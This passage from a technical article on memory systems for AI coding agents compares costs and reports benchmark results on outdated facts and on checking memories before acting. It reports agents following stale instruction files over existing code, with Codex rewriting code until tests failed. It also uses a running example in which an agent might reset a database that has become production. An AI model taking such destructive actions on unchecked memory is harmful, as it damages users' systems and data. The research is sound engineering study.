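Cache misses can also happen before the cache expires. Each model has its own cache, so switching models mid-conversation means paying for the whole history again. Putting the current time or newly retrieved memories near the top of the prompt breaks the match on every turn. Like Hermes, Claude Code keeps its loaded memory fixed during a session, and it reloads the index only after the user clears or compacts the conversation. Both providers report cached tokens with each response, so builders can check for these problems. If cache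 writes stay high turn after turn, something near the start of the prompt is changing.

### A formula for each design

All three designs send the fixed prompt $F$ and the current session so far, $S$. They differ in what they bring from earlier sessions and in what it costs to store it. With a warm cache, one turn that adds $a$ new tokens and generates $O$ tokens of output costs:

$$\begin{aligned}
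\text{Append-only history:}\quad & p_{\text{read}}(F+S+H) + p_{\text{write}}\,a + p_{\text{out}}O + Q\\
\text{Capped layered memory:}\quad & p_{\text{read}}(F+S+I) + p_{\text{write}}\,a + p_{\text{out}}O + D + W_{\text{notes}} + Q\\
\text{Vector retrieval:}\quad & p_{\text{read}}(F+S) + p_{\text{write}}\,a + p_{\text{new}}K + p_{\text{out}}O + W_{\text{extract}} + Q
\end{aligned}$$

$H$ is the history from earlier sessions, $I$ the index, and $K$ the retrieved text. $D$ is the cost of opening topic files, $W$ the cost of writing memories, and $Q$ the cost of checking them. After the cache expires, $p_{\text{write}}$ replaces $p_{\text{read}}$ for one turn.

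Writing to an append-only history uses no tokens, but the model reads the history, $H$, on every turn, and it keeps growing. A capped index limits $I$, but writing a note or opening a topic file usually takes an extra call that rereads the context. Retrieved text changes with every request, so it rarely benefits from the cache, but there is little of it. Most of the cost of retrieval comes from the model calls for extraction, $W_{\text{extract}}$. A system that embeds the raw messages avoids nearly all of this cost.

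None of the designs removes $S$, so the model still rereads a long session on every turn, even when the memory is small. Retrieval can make the session grow faster if the harness leaves each batch of retrieved memories in the conversation.

Checking a memory takes at least one more turn, so its price depends mostly on how many tokens are already in the context. Suppose the agent reads a configuration file to see whether db-2 is still a test database, generating 100 tokens and getting 500 back. On Opus 5.5, this costs about $0.025 with 100,000 tokens in the context and $0.009 with 20,000. Designs that keep the context small therefore also make checks cheaper.

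### A worked example with measured costs

*Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) measured the costs of sending a full history and of using a Mem0 store. The tests used 500 conversations, averaging about 101,600 tokens each, from LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. In the full-history setup, GPT-5-mini read the entire conversation before answering. In the memory setup, the smaller GPT-5-nano first extracted facts from the conversation, and GPT-5-mini then answered from the 20 facts closest to the question, which totaled about 1,046 tokens.

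Extracting facts cost $0.0435 per conversation, and answering each question from the retrieved facts cost about $0.0013. With the full history, the first question cost $0.0265 and each later one cost $0.0036, given a 90% discount on cached input. These figures imply a price of $0.25 per million tokens of new input, plus about $0.0011 per question to generate the answer.

At the same prices, a capped index would cost an estimated $0.0031 for the first question and $0.0017 for each later one, plus $0.0435 for writing the notes. A full 25 KB index is about 6,250 tokens, at four characters per token. The estimate assumes that each question requires one topic file of 1,000 tokens, which the agent opens with a separate call that generates almost no output, and that writing the notes costs as much as Mem0's extraction.

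| Questions asked | Full history, cache always warm | Full history, cache always expired | Mem0 | Capped index (partly assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.0265 | $0.0265 | $0.0450 | $0.0466 |
| 5 | $0.0408 | $0.1325 | $0.0502 | $0.0532 |
| 10 | $0.0588 | $0.2650 | $0.0568 | $0.0615 |
| 20 | $0.0947 | $0.5300 | $0.0700 | $0.0782 |

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit put the break-even point between Mem0 and the full history at about ten questions, and at 20 questions Mem0 was 26% cheaper. The capped index becomes cheaper than the full history at the twelfth question. It costs more per question than Mem0 because it needs an extra call to open a file. If a line in the index already contains the answer, a question costs about $0.0013, the same as with Mem0.

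The expired-cache column is calculated from their first-question price, and it changes the result more than anything else in the table. Their break-even point assumes every question after the first arrives while the cache is warm. For someone who asks one question a day, Mem0 is already cheaper at the second question.

Larger discounts on cached reads would delay the point at which Mem0 becomes cheaper. With today's surcharge for cache writes and all other prices unchanged, that point would come at about the 7th question if cached reads cost a tenth of ordinary input, the 14th if they cost a twentieth, and the 34th if they cost a fortieth. The ten-question figure is thus specific to one model's prices in early 2026, but the method of calculating it remains useful.

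### When the history keeps growing

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit stored each conversation in a single pass and then asked questions about it. They note that a deployed memory would have to update as new information arrives. Continued use raises the cost of both designs, because the full history gets longer and the memory system has to extract facts from each new message.

Extraction cost about $0.43 per million tokens of conversation, which is 1.7 times the price of sending the text to GPT-5-mini once and 17 times the price of rereading it from the cache. If 1,000 new tokens arrive between questions, Mem0 still becomes cheaper at the tenth question, because the new tokens raise the cost of both approaches by nearly the same amount. But this user starts with a history of 101,600 tokens. If the user starts with no history and adds 1,000 tokens per turn, Mem0 becomes cheaper only after about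 37 turns, because rereading the history costs little while it is short.

Sharma and Lall (2026), in *When Does Selection Replace Extraction?*, use a cost formula that suits continued use better:

$$\text{cost per question} = r\,c_{\text{store}} + c_{\text{read}} + c_{\text{answer}},$$

where $r$ is the number of messages stored for each question asked. In their tests on LoCoMo, $r$ was 4. Mem0 cost $1.32 per 1,000 messages to write, so each question cost about $0.0054 in total. Sending the whole conversation of about 23,600 tokens cost $0.0036, even at the full input price. Mem0 would have been cheaper only with fewer than about 2.7 stored messages per question. A coding agent, which may take dozens of turns to answer one request, is much further from that ratio if the memory layer extracts facts after every turn.

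Batching makes a large difference to the write cost. LoCoMo messages average about 38 tokens, so Mem0's write cost comes to roughly $35 per million tokens of conversation, about 80 times what Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit paid. They used a different extraction model and different conversations, but they also processed messages in groups of ten. Sharma and Lall ran Mem0 with its default of one model call per message, which resends the extraction instructions with every short message. A builder can save most of this cost by extracting in batches, but new facts then take longer to become searchable.

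Extraction also generates far more text than it stores. From the 500 LongMemEval conversations, GPT-5-nano produced 41.6 million output tokens, but the resulting records contained only 1.8 million. Much of the rest was probably reasoning.

*Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the cost of building memory for coding agents with its own system, also called Memorix, and with Mem0, the file-based OpenViking and the graph-based MemOS. In Memorix, an agent chooses in advance the files that a project needs, fixes their versions and places them in the project directory, where later agents read them as ordinary files. Each system built its memory from the same records of 300 past coding tasks, and an agent then attempted 99 related tasks.

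| Memory | Build time | Build cost | Storage | Total cost per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | $0.089 | 44.4% |
| Memorix | 2.2 hours | $1.66 | 0.53 GiB | $0.099 | 64.6% |
| OpenViking | 8.4 hours | $77.70 | 0.73 GiB | $0.877 | 57.6% |
| Mem0 | 27.2 hours | $39.30 | 1.06 GiB | $0.498 | 50.5% |
| MemOS | 84.5 hours | $973 | 11.8 GiB | $9.94 | 59.6% |

The 99 attempts cost $8 to $11 in total with each memory, so nearly all of the cost difference comes from building the memory. Compared with an agent without memory, each additional solved task cost about 5 cents with Memorix, $6 to $7 with OpenViking or Mem0, and $65 with MemOS. Running more tasks would lower the build cost per task, but after 99 tasks MemOS still cost 100 times as much per task as Memorix.

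Memorix was cheap to build because its agent mostly reread cached text (55 million tokens) and generated under a million tokens of output, while MemOS generated 783 million. Cached input on the DeepSeek model in the test cost a fiftieth as much as new input, which favours this approach. Memorix's designers made these measurements themselves, on projects where related tasks need much the same material. Zhang and colleagues expect choosing files in advance to work less well where the relevant material keeps changing.

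### Cost against accuracy

The cost comparison also has to account for wrong answers. On LongMemEval, GPT-5-mini answered 82.4% of questions correctly with the full history and 49.0% with Mem0. At 20 questions per conversation, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's figures come to $0.0057 per correct answer with the full history and $0.0071 with Mem0. By this measure, Mem0 breaks even after about 37 questions instead of ten. The measure treats a wrong answer as useless but harmless, whereas an agent that wrongly believes it may reset db-2 could do serious damage.

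The gap was similar on LoCoMo, at 92.9% against 57.7%. On PersonaMem v2, which tests whether answers fit a user's lasting traits and preferences, the gap was smaller, at 69.8% against 62.5%. Extraction preserves these traits and preferences well but often loses dates and passing details. In one case, Mem0 had stored only an interest in art-themed day trips, and the model answered zero instead of seven when asked how many days had passed between two museum visits.

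No search could have found the answer, because that fact was missing from the store. Extraction had reduced each conversation to about 2,900 tokens, 1/35 of its original length. The low score could therefore come from extraction, which discards information, or from retrieval, which gives the model only part of what is stored.

Sharma and Lall's system uses retrieval without extraction. It stores every message unchanged and finds the 30 closest to the question by cosine similarity. Jev, a model that rates fixed options instead of writing text, then judges which of these are relevant, and GPT-4o-mini answers from the best three. On LongMemEval, GPT-4o-mini answered 66.8% of questions correctly from 534 tokens of retrieved text and 63.0% from the full history of about 111,800 tokens. This difference in accuracy could be due to chance ($p$ = 0.13). Each question cost $0.0006 with retrieval and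 $0.0169 with the full history.

With 20 messages instead of three, chosen by cosine similarity alone and without Jev, GPT-4o-mini reached 72.8% while using 4% of the tokens in the full history.

Both studies used the same embedding model, so a rough comparison is possible. GPT-4o-mini scored 57.7% with three unedited messages found by similarity alone, while the newer GPT-5-mini scored 49.0% with 20 extracted facts. Retrieval is unlikely to explain the lower score. Sharma and Lall also describe a more direct test, An's *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026), which changed only the stored text within one system. Verbatim passages scored higher than extracted material by 22.0 percentage points on LongMemEval and 15.9 on LoCoMo.

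But extraction doesn't always lose this much. Sharma and Lall also tested their own extraction system, engram v2, which keeps a source quotation and dates with each fact. On LoCoMo, with about 250 tokens of retrieved text, it scored 77.5%, against 77.0% for unedited messages. The unedited messages passed a preregistered test of whether they were at most five points worse. With 20 retrieved items, engram v2 scored 82.4%, the best result in the study, and Mem0 scored 78.7%, about the same as the full history's 78.3%. What an extractor keeps seems to matter more than whether a system uses one. But engram v2 cost about 3,000 times as much to write as the unedited messages did. Sharma and Lall didn't run it on LongMemEval, so these results don't cover histories of 100,000 tokens.

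The answering model explains part of the disagreement between the studies. With the full LongMemEval history, GPT-5-mini scored 82.4%, GPT-4o-mini 63.0% and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B 48.2%. Selecting a few messages helps a model that handles long contexts poorly, but may help a model that handles them well much less. The studies also used different grading instructions, and the 66.8% and 63.0% scores exclude 30 questions whose answers were not in the history. Neither study tested GPT-5-mini with a few unedited messages from LongMemEval, which would show how much of the 33-point gap comes from extraction. A builder can run that comparison for a few dollars on a sample of real questions, using the model the product will use.

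That sample should include questions whose answers aren't in the history. On the 30 such questions in LongMemEval, GPT-4o-mini correctly declined to answer 70% of the time with the full history and 43% with three selected messages. On LoCoMo, the model declined 64% of unanswerable questions when cosine similarity chose the three messages, but only 54% when Jev, the better selector, chose them. Sharma and Lall suggest that relevant-looking text makes a model less likely to say that something was never mentioned.

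## Testing for outdated facts

A memory can be true when the agent saves it but false by the time the agent reads it. Four failures can turn an outdated memory into a wrong answer, and they need different fixes. The table describes them using the db-2 example, in which the test database became the production database on day 30.

| Failure | What happens on day 31 | Designs that invite it |
|---|---|---|
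| Stale retrieval | The model reads only that db-2 is for tests | Vector stores, and an index that nobody corrected |
| Contamination | The model reads both the old and the new statement | Full histories, and vector stores that return several items |
| Unused update | The model reads that db-2 is now production but plans a reset anyway | All three |
| Missed dependency | The entry for db-2 is correct, but another note still calls the nightly reset script safe | All three, especially where related facts sit in separate notes |

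An append-only history holds every version of a fact, so a view that includes the correction will often include the original too. A vector store may return any version. A capped index normally holds one version, which avoids contradictions, but if nobody updates it when the fact changes, it is wrong in every session.

### How often search returns the old version

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured stale retrieval on 892 real facts from Wikidata, such as which team an athlete plays for. Each fact changed at least once between 2010 and 2020. Murshed used 424 of them for tuning and 468 for the test. The memory received one sentence for each version of a fact, in chronological order, with the year stored separately. The questions named the subject and gave no hint of the answer, as in "Which team does Peter Sagan play for now?"

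| Memory policy | Current version first | Outdated version first | Both in the top five | Items stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 46.4% | 53.0% | 97.4% | 995 |
| Cosine similarity, then the newer of the top two | 92.5% | 4.9% | 97.4% | 995 |
| Cosine similarity with extra weight for recent items | 78.4% | 20.3% | 93.6% | 995 |
| Overwrite a stored item if the new one is similar enough | 85.9% | 7.3% | 13.7% | 513 |
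| Overwrite a stored item if the new one names the same subject | 97.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 467 |

In the remaining cases, the first result was about a different fact.

Plain cosine search ranked the current version of a fact first 46.4% of the time, about the same as chance. Every version of a fact names the same subject, so all of them match the question about equally well, and small differences in wording decide the order. If a fact has $v$ versions, the current one should come first about $1/v$ of the time, which gives 48% for the average of 2.1 versions. A request can also match the old version more closely, as "clean up the test data" did in the earlier db-2 example, and results on such requests are likely to be worse.

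Reranking by date takes the two most similar items and puts the newer one first. It raised the share of first results that were current to 92.5% but left contamination at 97.4%, because the search still returned the same five items. It put the current version first for 96.7% of the 423 facts with two versions, but for only 53.3% of the 45 facts with three or more, because the newest version was often not among the two candidates. Reranking is therefore least reliable for facts that change often, such as which release is running on a server.

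### Identical first results, different answers

Murshed then gave the top five results to two language models, Qwen2.5-14B and GLM-4.6, and checked their answers. Although reranking had doubled the share of first results that were current, Qwen's accuracy fell from 55.8% to 32.9%. GLM's rose only from 61.1% to 67.7%.

To find out why, Murshed compared two policies that returned the same first result for all 468 questions. Both matched each question to the subject it named and put that subject's newest statement first. One kept every older version in the store, and the other overwrote them.

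| Policy | Qwen, no dates | GLM, no dates | Qwen, dates shown | GLM, dates shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first, older versions kept | 32.7% | 68.4% | 98.3% | 95.7% |
| Newest first, older versions overwritten | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 97.2% |

Without dates, the policies differed by 65.6 percentage points with Qwen and 29.5 with GLM. The first result was always the same, so the difference must have come from the other four results. When those included older versions, the models received several contradictory statements with no indication of which was current.

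Qwen mostly relied on whichever statement came last. In contexts that Murshed built by hand, it answered 99.1% of questions correctly from the current statement alone, 85.0% when an outdated statement came before it and 31.4% when the outdated one came after it. Retrieval systems usually list the best match first, which puts the outdated versions last, closest to the question. Reversing the list raised Qwen's accuracy with reranked results from 32.9% to 70.3%. With GLM, the order made little difference (63.7% and 59.2%), but one outdated statement still lowered its accuracy by at least 35 points.

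Showing the year beside each statement nearly closed the gap for both models. This is an easy fix for an append-only history, which usually has timestamps already, as long as the harness includes them in the text the model reads. The dates must be correct and show when a fact changed, but the Mem0 releases in the study returned only the times when the store had created or updated an item.

These contexts held only five short statements, but a long history can contain dozens of old values. *Unable to Forget* (2025) describes a test in which a text repeatedly updates up to 46 items and the model has to give each item's latest value. That value is easy to find because it is always the last one given, but earlier values interfere with recalling it. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), old values disrupted recall of new ones more than new values disrupted recall of old ones in all 39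 models tested. More than 97% of the wrong answers gave no sign of uncertainty, so a user could not have told them from correct ones.

### An outdated fact does more harm than an unrelated one

Contamination could be harmful only because extra text distracts the model. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* by keeping the amount of text constant. They used a benchmark of numbered statements and told the models that when two statements conflict, the one with the higher number replaces the other. For each of 74 questions with an old and a new answer, they built two sets of four statements. One set contained the newest statement and three unrelated ones. The other contained the newest statement, the outdated one and two unrelated ones.

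Both models answered every question correctly from the first set. With the outdated statement present, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell to 44.6% and Qwen3-14B's to 87.8%. In all 50 wrong answers, the models gave the outdated value.

Retrieving more text lowered accuracy. With a memory of 455 statements, Qwen2.5-7B answered 45% of 100 questions correctly from 64 tokens of retrieved text and 32% from 512 tokens, although the newest statement was always included. With 2,310 statements, accuracy fell from 69% to 58%. Retrieving more items can bring up one that would otherwise be missed in a crowded store, but this benefit has to be weighed against the added confusion when a fact has changed.

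The numbering helped these models less than the dates helped Murshed's. The benchmark's invented facts may explain part of the difference. For example, one memory first names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, which is true, and later names Thomas Kyd. A model that answers "Beaumarchais" may be relying on what it learned in training. A project's own facts, such as the status of db-2, don't have this problem. Model size probably matters too, since the 14-billion-parameter model did much better than the smaller one.

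### Recognising that two statements concern one fact

Overwriting removes contamination only if the software detects that a new statement replaces an old one. This was easy in Murshed's main test because every sentence used the subject's full name. People usually give a full name once and then shorten it, so Murshed repeated the test with short forms in later statements, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard.

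| How the software matches statements | Current version first, full names | Current version first, short names |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity above a threshold | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| Exact match with a list of names | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| GLM-4.6 compares the new statement with the four nearest | 84.6% | 45.9% |
| Approximate spelling match with a list of names | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| Approximate match, for the question as well | 98.9% | 83.1% |
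| List of names and short forms, for the question as well | 99.4% | 91.2% |
| Perfect matching of statements, ordinary search | 97.9% | 82.7% |

The similarity threshold depends on both sentences using the same name, so it fails when one uses a short form, and the old version stays in the store beside the new one. GLM-4.6 was usually given the right candidate but did not merge the two statements. Even perfect matching lost 15 points, because the question used the full name and the surviving statement often didn't, so the search missed it. Matching names in the question as well as in the statements recovers much of this loss without another model call.

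A builder can do the same with a list of a project's databases, services and teams, including the informal names people use for them. If developers call db-2 "the staging DB", the list should map that name to db-2. Matching gets harder as the list grows. With Murshed's list of 468 names, approximate matching for statements and questions did as well as perfect matching, but when Murshed expanded the list to 2,995 names, it scored 19.7 points lower than perfect matching. Most software projects have far fewer systems to name.

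### Overwriting or keeping the old version

Overwriting can destroy a correct memory. In Murshed's test with the similarity threshold, the software overwrote an item 482 times. In 73 of those cases, the old item was about a different fact from the new one, and 26 facts ended up with no item in the store. The alternative is to mark the old version as replaced and leave it in the store. With good matching, this gave the same accuracy as overwriting and used about twice the storage, 995 items instead of 467. Keeping the old version also lets someone undo a mistaken match.

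Outdated statements can also arrive late. A developer reading an old document might say on day 32 that db-2 is the test database, and software that keeps whatever arrived last would replace the correct statement. When Murshed made the old version arrive last for a quarter of the facts, the score for overwriting by subject name fell from 97.2% to 72.9%. Contamination stayed at zero, so nothing in the retrieved text would have alerted the model. Overwriting only when the new statement has a later date restored the 97.2%, but this rule depends on correct dates and scored 48.8% when they were scrambled.

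Marking old versions also doesn't help if the search ignores the marks. Graphiti is an open-source memory that stores facts as a graph. In a smaller test of 150 changing facts with 179 replacements, it marked 157 outdated facts. Its default search returned marked and unmarked facts together, and the current version came first for 34.7% of questions. Putting unmarked facts first raised this to 83.3%, and Qwen's share of correct answers rose from 59.3% to 89.3%.

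Murshed's results for Mem0 depended on the release. Version 2.0.11, which only adds memories, stored 329 statements as 857 items. Its top five results contained both a current and an outdated value for 94.7% of questions, and Qwen answered 62.7% correctly. With an older release that could update and delete memories, Qwen answered 72.0% correctly.

An agent can't answer questions about the past if its memory has overwritten the facts it needs. In a test by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, a system that rewrote memories in place answered 42% of such questions correctly, while most systems that kept the old records answered all of them correctly. For most agents, it is safer to mark the old version of a fact as replaced, leave it out of ordinary searches, and return it when a request concerns the past.

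### One outdated line in every session

A capped index or an instruction file can hold just one version of a fact, which may be outdated because nobody has corrected it. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) reports outdated references to code in the instruction files of 23.0% of 356 repositories.

An agent may follow an outdated line even when it has seen evidence against it. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex CLI each added a feature to every project twice, and 90.1% of their choices followed the file. Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 runs, and the project's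 tests then failed in 17 of them.

According to Xu and Wu, this happens because the harness presents the file as instructions and the code as tool output, and developers train models to give instructions priority. Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code when documentation disagrees with it and to report the conflict. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%.

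The tests ran with Claude Code's automatic memory turned off, so applying the result to MEMORY.md is an inference. The sentence would also not help with db-2 unless something in the repository shows that db-2's status has changed.

Outdated lines in instruction files can persist because agents work around them. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three outdated lines from real repositories and ran two models on 22 bug fixes, with each line left as it was, corrected or removed. One line gave a test command for a folder that had moved. The agents ran that command in 78 of 80 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about two more tool calls per run than with the corrected line. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, its first check of the fix ran no tests. The agents still fixed nearly every bug, so measuring only the success rate would have missed the problem.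 None of them corrected the file in any of the 732 runs.

Removing the test command saved Sonnet no calls compared with leaving the outdated one in, because Sonnet then had to work out how to run the tests. Correcting a useful line is therefore better than deleting it. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a script that helps find lines to correct. At the start of each session, it compares recent code changes with a list of which documents cover which code, and warns the agent if the code changed but the document didn't.

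### Updates that the model reads but does not use

People often reveal that something has changed without saying so directly. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 400 such cases, set inside chat histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of them, an earlier and a later remark concern the same fact. For example, a user whose home is in Seattle later talks about getting the electricity and water connected at a Portland apartment they have just moved into. In the other half, a change to one fact undermines another, as when a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg.

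Each case comes with three requests. For the cyclist, one asks whether the user still cycles to work, another asks for a bike maintenance plan as if the user still did, and the last asks for a commuting plan without mentioning the bicycle or the injury. The table gives the share of responses that a language model judged acceptable. Its judgments matched those of human judges 95.8% of the time.

| Request | Gemini 3.1 Pro, full history | Mem0 | LightMem | CUPMEM |
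|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same fact: direct question | 92.0% | 17.0% | 52.5% | 91.0% |
| Same fact: request assumes the old version | 30.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 78.0% |
| Same fact: open-ended task | 71.0% | 22.0% | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Dependent fact: direct question | 69.0% | 3.5% | 21.5% | 89.0% |
| Dependent fact: request assumes the old version | 14.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 75.0% |
| Dependent fact: open-ended task | 55.0% | 6.5% | 7.5% | 43.0% |
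| Overall | 55.2% | 8.3% | 17.8% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, had the best score of the nine models that Chao and colleagues tested without a memory system. It usually recognised a change when asked about it directly but accepted the old fact when the request assumed it. The three memory systems in the table all used the older GPT-4o-mini, which scored 8.7% without a memory system, on histories that Chao and colleagues had shortened to fit its context window by removing some unrelated sessions. Because the underlying models differ, comparing the three systems with Gemini is of little use for judging memory design, and it is more useful to compare them with each other.

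Search failures explain only part of LightMem's low score. For the direct questions and the requests with a false assumption, it retrieved the new remark 77.5% of the time. Even then, it answered 56.1% of the direct questions and 99.0% of the requests incorrectly. Part of the problem began when LightMem stored the new remark. The three entries it retrieved for comparison included the old remark in 60.5% of cases, but it flagged only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update.

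CUPMEM, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, makes this decision when new information arrives. It sorts memories into categories such as health and location. If a user mentions a broken leg, for example, it looks for old memories in the health category and others the injury might affect, such as commuting. A language model then decides whether to keep each memory, mark it as stale, replace it or mark the current state as unknown. When answering, the system treats only active memories as current and rejects assumptions it has marked as stale.

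This greatly improved responses to requests with a false assumption, but CUPMEM handled only 32% and 43% of the open-ended tasks. A request for a commuting plan contains no false statement to reject, so the model has to infer that the injury matters.

Checking a finished answer often misses outdated assumptions when the task is open-ended. In Sun and He's *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026), GPT-5.5 checked the claims in draft responses and found the outdated assumption in 88% of responses to direct questions but only 38% of responses to open-ended tasks. A response may plan a weekend in Seattle without stating that the user lives there, which leaves no claim to check.

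Their system, StateAuditor, therefore starts by listing what has changed in the user's situation, then checks for each change whether the draft fits the current state. A language model proposes each change with one quotation for the old state and another for the new one. Ordinary code then checks that both quotations exist in memory and that the quotation for the new state is later. A model rewrites the draft if it depends on the old state.

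With Claude Sonnet 5 writing the responses, retrieval alone scored 39.5% on STALE, an earlier version of the auditor scored 68.6%, and the full system scored 73.6%. A control that had the same evidence and number of model calls but no list of changes scored 69.2%, so the gain over the earlier version comes mostly from that list. On open-ended tasks, the full system scored 80.5% where the remarks concerned the same fact and 75.5% where one fact depended on another. These scores cannot be compared directly with CUPMEM's because the two systems used different models to write the responses.

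The auditor also rewrote 80% of responses on examples without a conflict, mostly to ask the user an unnecessary question. A version that only made repairs rewrote 3% of them and still scored 72.3% on STALE. The full system cost about $0.34 per scenario of three requests and added about five seconds to a response. On a harder set of 120 scenarios, it brought no significant improvement.

### Carrying a change to dependent facts

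Wang and colleagues' PACMI records which memories depend on which. For example, the memory "db-2 is the test database" might support the conclusion "resetting db-2 loses nothing important", and the agent might have used that conclusion in a plan to run the reset script every night. When the day 30 remark arrives, a language model compares it with the stored memories and identifies the one about the test database as replaced. Ordinary code then follows the links and marks the conclusion as needing verification and the plan as valid only as history. All three stay in the store, but a search about the present ranks each one lower the more doubtful it is. Before the model answers, a separate check looks for outdated assumptions in the request.

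Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 cases with three questions each. PACMI answered 99% of the questions correctly, and the best of the five alternatives answered 90%. The whole difference came from questions that assumed an outdated fact.

The evidence for following the links is weaker than the overall score suggests. Without that step, PACMI made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance ($p$ = 0.057). Removing the check for outdated assumptions lowered accuracy much more, to 83%. Each case also had only six old memories and one new one, so the answering model usually received the new information with or without the links.

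The benchmark also supplied the links. A real agent would have to record them when it writes a note, or infer them later, and Wang and colleagues didn't test either. For now, a builder can ask the agent to name the facts that each plan or conclusion relies on, and to search all its notes for "db-2" whenever the status of db-2 changes. The search will miss any dependent note that doesn't mention db-2 by name.

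### A staleness test for builders

A builder can test for all four failures with facts from the project. The test needs a copy of the memory and harmless stand-ins for any live systems, because the agent may act on an outdated fact.

1. Choose about 30 facts that have changed, such as folder locations, owners and the status of databases. Include some that changed three times or more, some that people refer to by several names, and some on which another note depends. Add 30 facts that haven't changed, to catch a system that doubts everything.

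2. Enter the facts the way users would. State the old version in one session, run a few unrelated sessions, and then mention the change in passing. Let the agent or memory layer do its own writing.

3. Make each request in a new session, so that one answer can't influence the next. For db-2, ask whether it is still the test database, ask for a nightly reset script "since db-2 is only for tests", and ask the agent to free up space on the database servers. Also ask what db-2 was used for on day 20, to see whether the old version is still available.

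4. Save the contents of the memory, the text the model read, and what the agent answered or did. The table shows how to find the cause of an error.

| Stored in memory | Read by the model | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version only | Old version only | The system didn't save the change, or a late report overwrote it | How it writes and replaces memories |
| Both versions | Old version only | Stale retrieval | Name matching and ranking by date |
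| Both versions | Both versions | Contamination | Show dates, or leave out replaced versions |
| New version only | New version only | Unused update | Check the planned answer or action against recent changes |
| New version and an outdated dependent note | The dependent note | Missed dependency | Record what each note relies on |

5. Repeat the requests with the memory corrected by hand and with the entry removed, as Mehtiyev and colleagues did. Count tool calls as well as correct results, since an agent may recover from an outdated fact at a cost that the success rate doesn't show.

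6. Change one condition at a time: show or hide dates, reverse the order of retrieved items, shorten names, and let an old report arrive late. In Murshed's tests, each of these changed some designs' results by tens of points.

A system can pass every trial in a small test and still have a substantial failure rate. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-f)^n$. A system that fails 9.5% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 30 trials in a row, so 30 correct results can't rule out a failure rate of almost one in ten. By the same 5% threshold, ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 trials. Murshed's results for Mem0 changed with both the release and the model that ran it, so the builder should repeat the test after updating either.

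## Checking a memory before acting on it

None of the three designs checks whether a memory is still true. A builder has to add verification before use, which means comparing a memory with its source or with the live system before the agent acts on it. Any of the designs can include it, because its parts attach to individual memories, the prompt or the agent's tools.

| Added part | Where it goes | What it leaves open |
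|---|---|---|
| Citation of a source | A history record, the header of a topic file, or the metadata of a vector item | Whether the source still applies |
| Timestamp | The same places | Whether anything has changed since |
| Instruction to check | The prompt | Whether the agent follows it |
| Enforced check | The tool that carries out the action | Anything the agent does with other tools |

To find out whether a memory is still true, an agent has to check something that would have changed if it weren't. For the day 1 memory about db-2, that could be the label in the hosting service or the list of applications connected to the database. If the agent only rereads the old transcript, it will find the developer's remark and no reason to doubt it. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a memory system for teams of agents, addresses this problem by keeping a statement's link to its source separate from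 its link to a later event that made it invalid. A booking confirmation, for example, is still authentic and traceable after someone cancels the booking.

### What Claude Code adds

Claude Code stamps a "modified" time in the header of a topic file, but this records when the file was last written, not when anyone last verified the fact. If the agent reworded the db-2 note on day 25, the note would carry that date even though nobody had looked at the database since day 1. The index has no header, so its line about db-2, which loads in every session, has no date unless the agent writes one into it.

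The Claude Code prompt that Park and colleagues captured also tells the model that memories "reflect what was true when written", and that if a memory names a file, function or flag, it should "verify it still exists before recommending it". This check catches renamed files and deleted functions, but it wouldn't catch the change to db-2, because db-2 still exists on day 31.

A more general instruction in the same prompt comes closer: "Before deleting or overwriting, look at the target." An agent that did this before the cleanup might find customer tables in db-2. Under the prompt, the agent must also confirm actions that are hard to reverse, unless it has durable authorisation. It could mistake a remembered remark that anyone may reset db-2 for such authorisation, although the prompt limits approval to the context in which it was given.

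All of these are instructions, so they work only if the model follows them. Claude Code enforces one check itself. Its Edit tool fails unless the agent has read the file in the current conversation and the text to be replaced matches the file exactly. An agent therefore can't use this tool to edit a file from memory alone. A shell command that resets a database has no such check unless the builder adds one.

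Claude Code's rule against saving what the code already shows makes memories harder to check. The agent can't confirm most of the remaining memories by reading the code, so it has to ask a person or query another system.

### How GitHub Copilot checks cited code

GitHub Copilot, a family of coding agents, stores facts that agents can confirm in the code. GitHub considered a background service that would remove duplicates, resolve conflicts and delete outdated entries. It decided that this would be complex and expensive, and that agents would still have to reconcile memories with the code when they read them. One reason is that a project has many branches, or parallel versions of its code, and a fact can be true in one branch but not in another. Copilot therefore checks each memory when an agent is about to use it.

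1. When an agent finds something likely to matter in later tasks, it calls a tool that saves the fact, the reason it matters, and citations of the supporting lines of code. In GitHub's example, an agent reviewing a change notices that a version number has to match in three places. The memory cites line 12 of a client file, line 8 of a server file and line 37 of the documentation.

2. When a new session starts, the harness puts the most recent memories for that repository into the prompt.

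3. Before applying a memory, the agent reads the cited lines in the branch it is working on.

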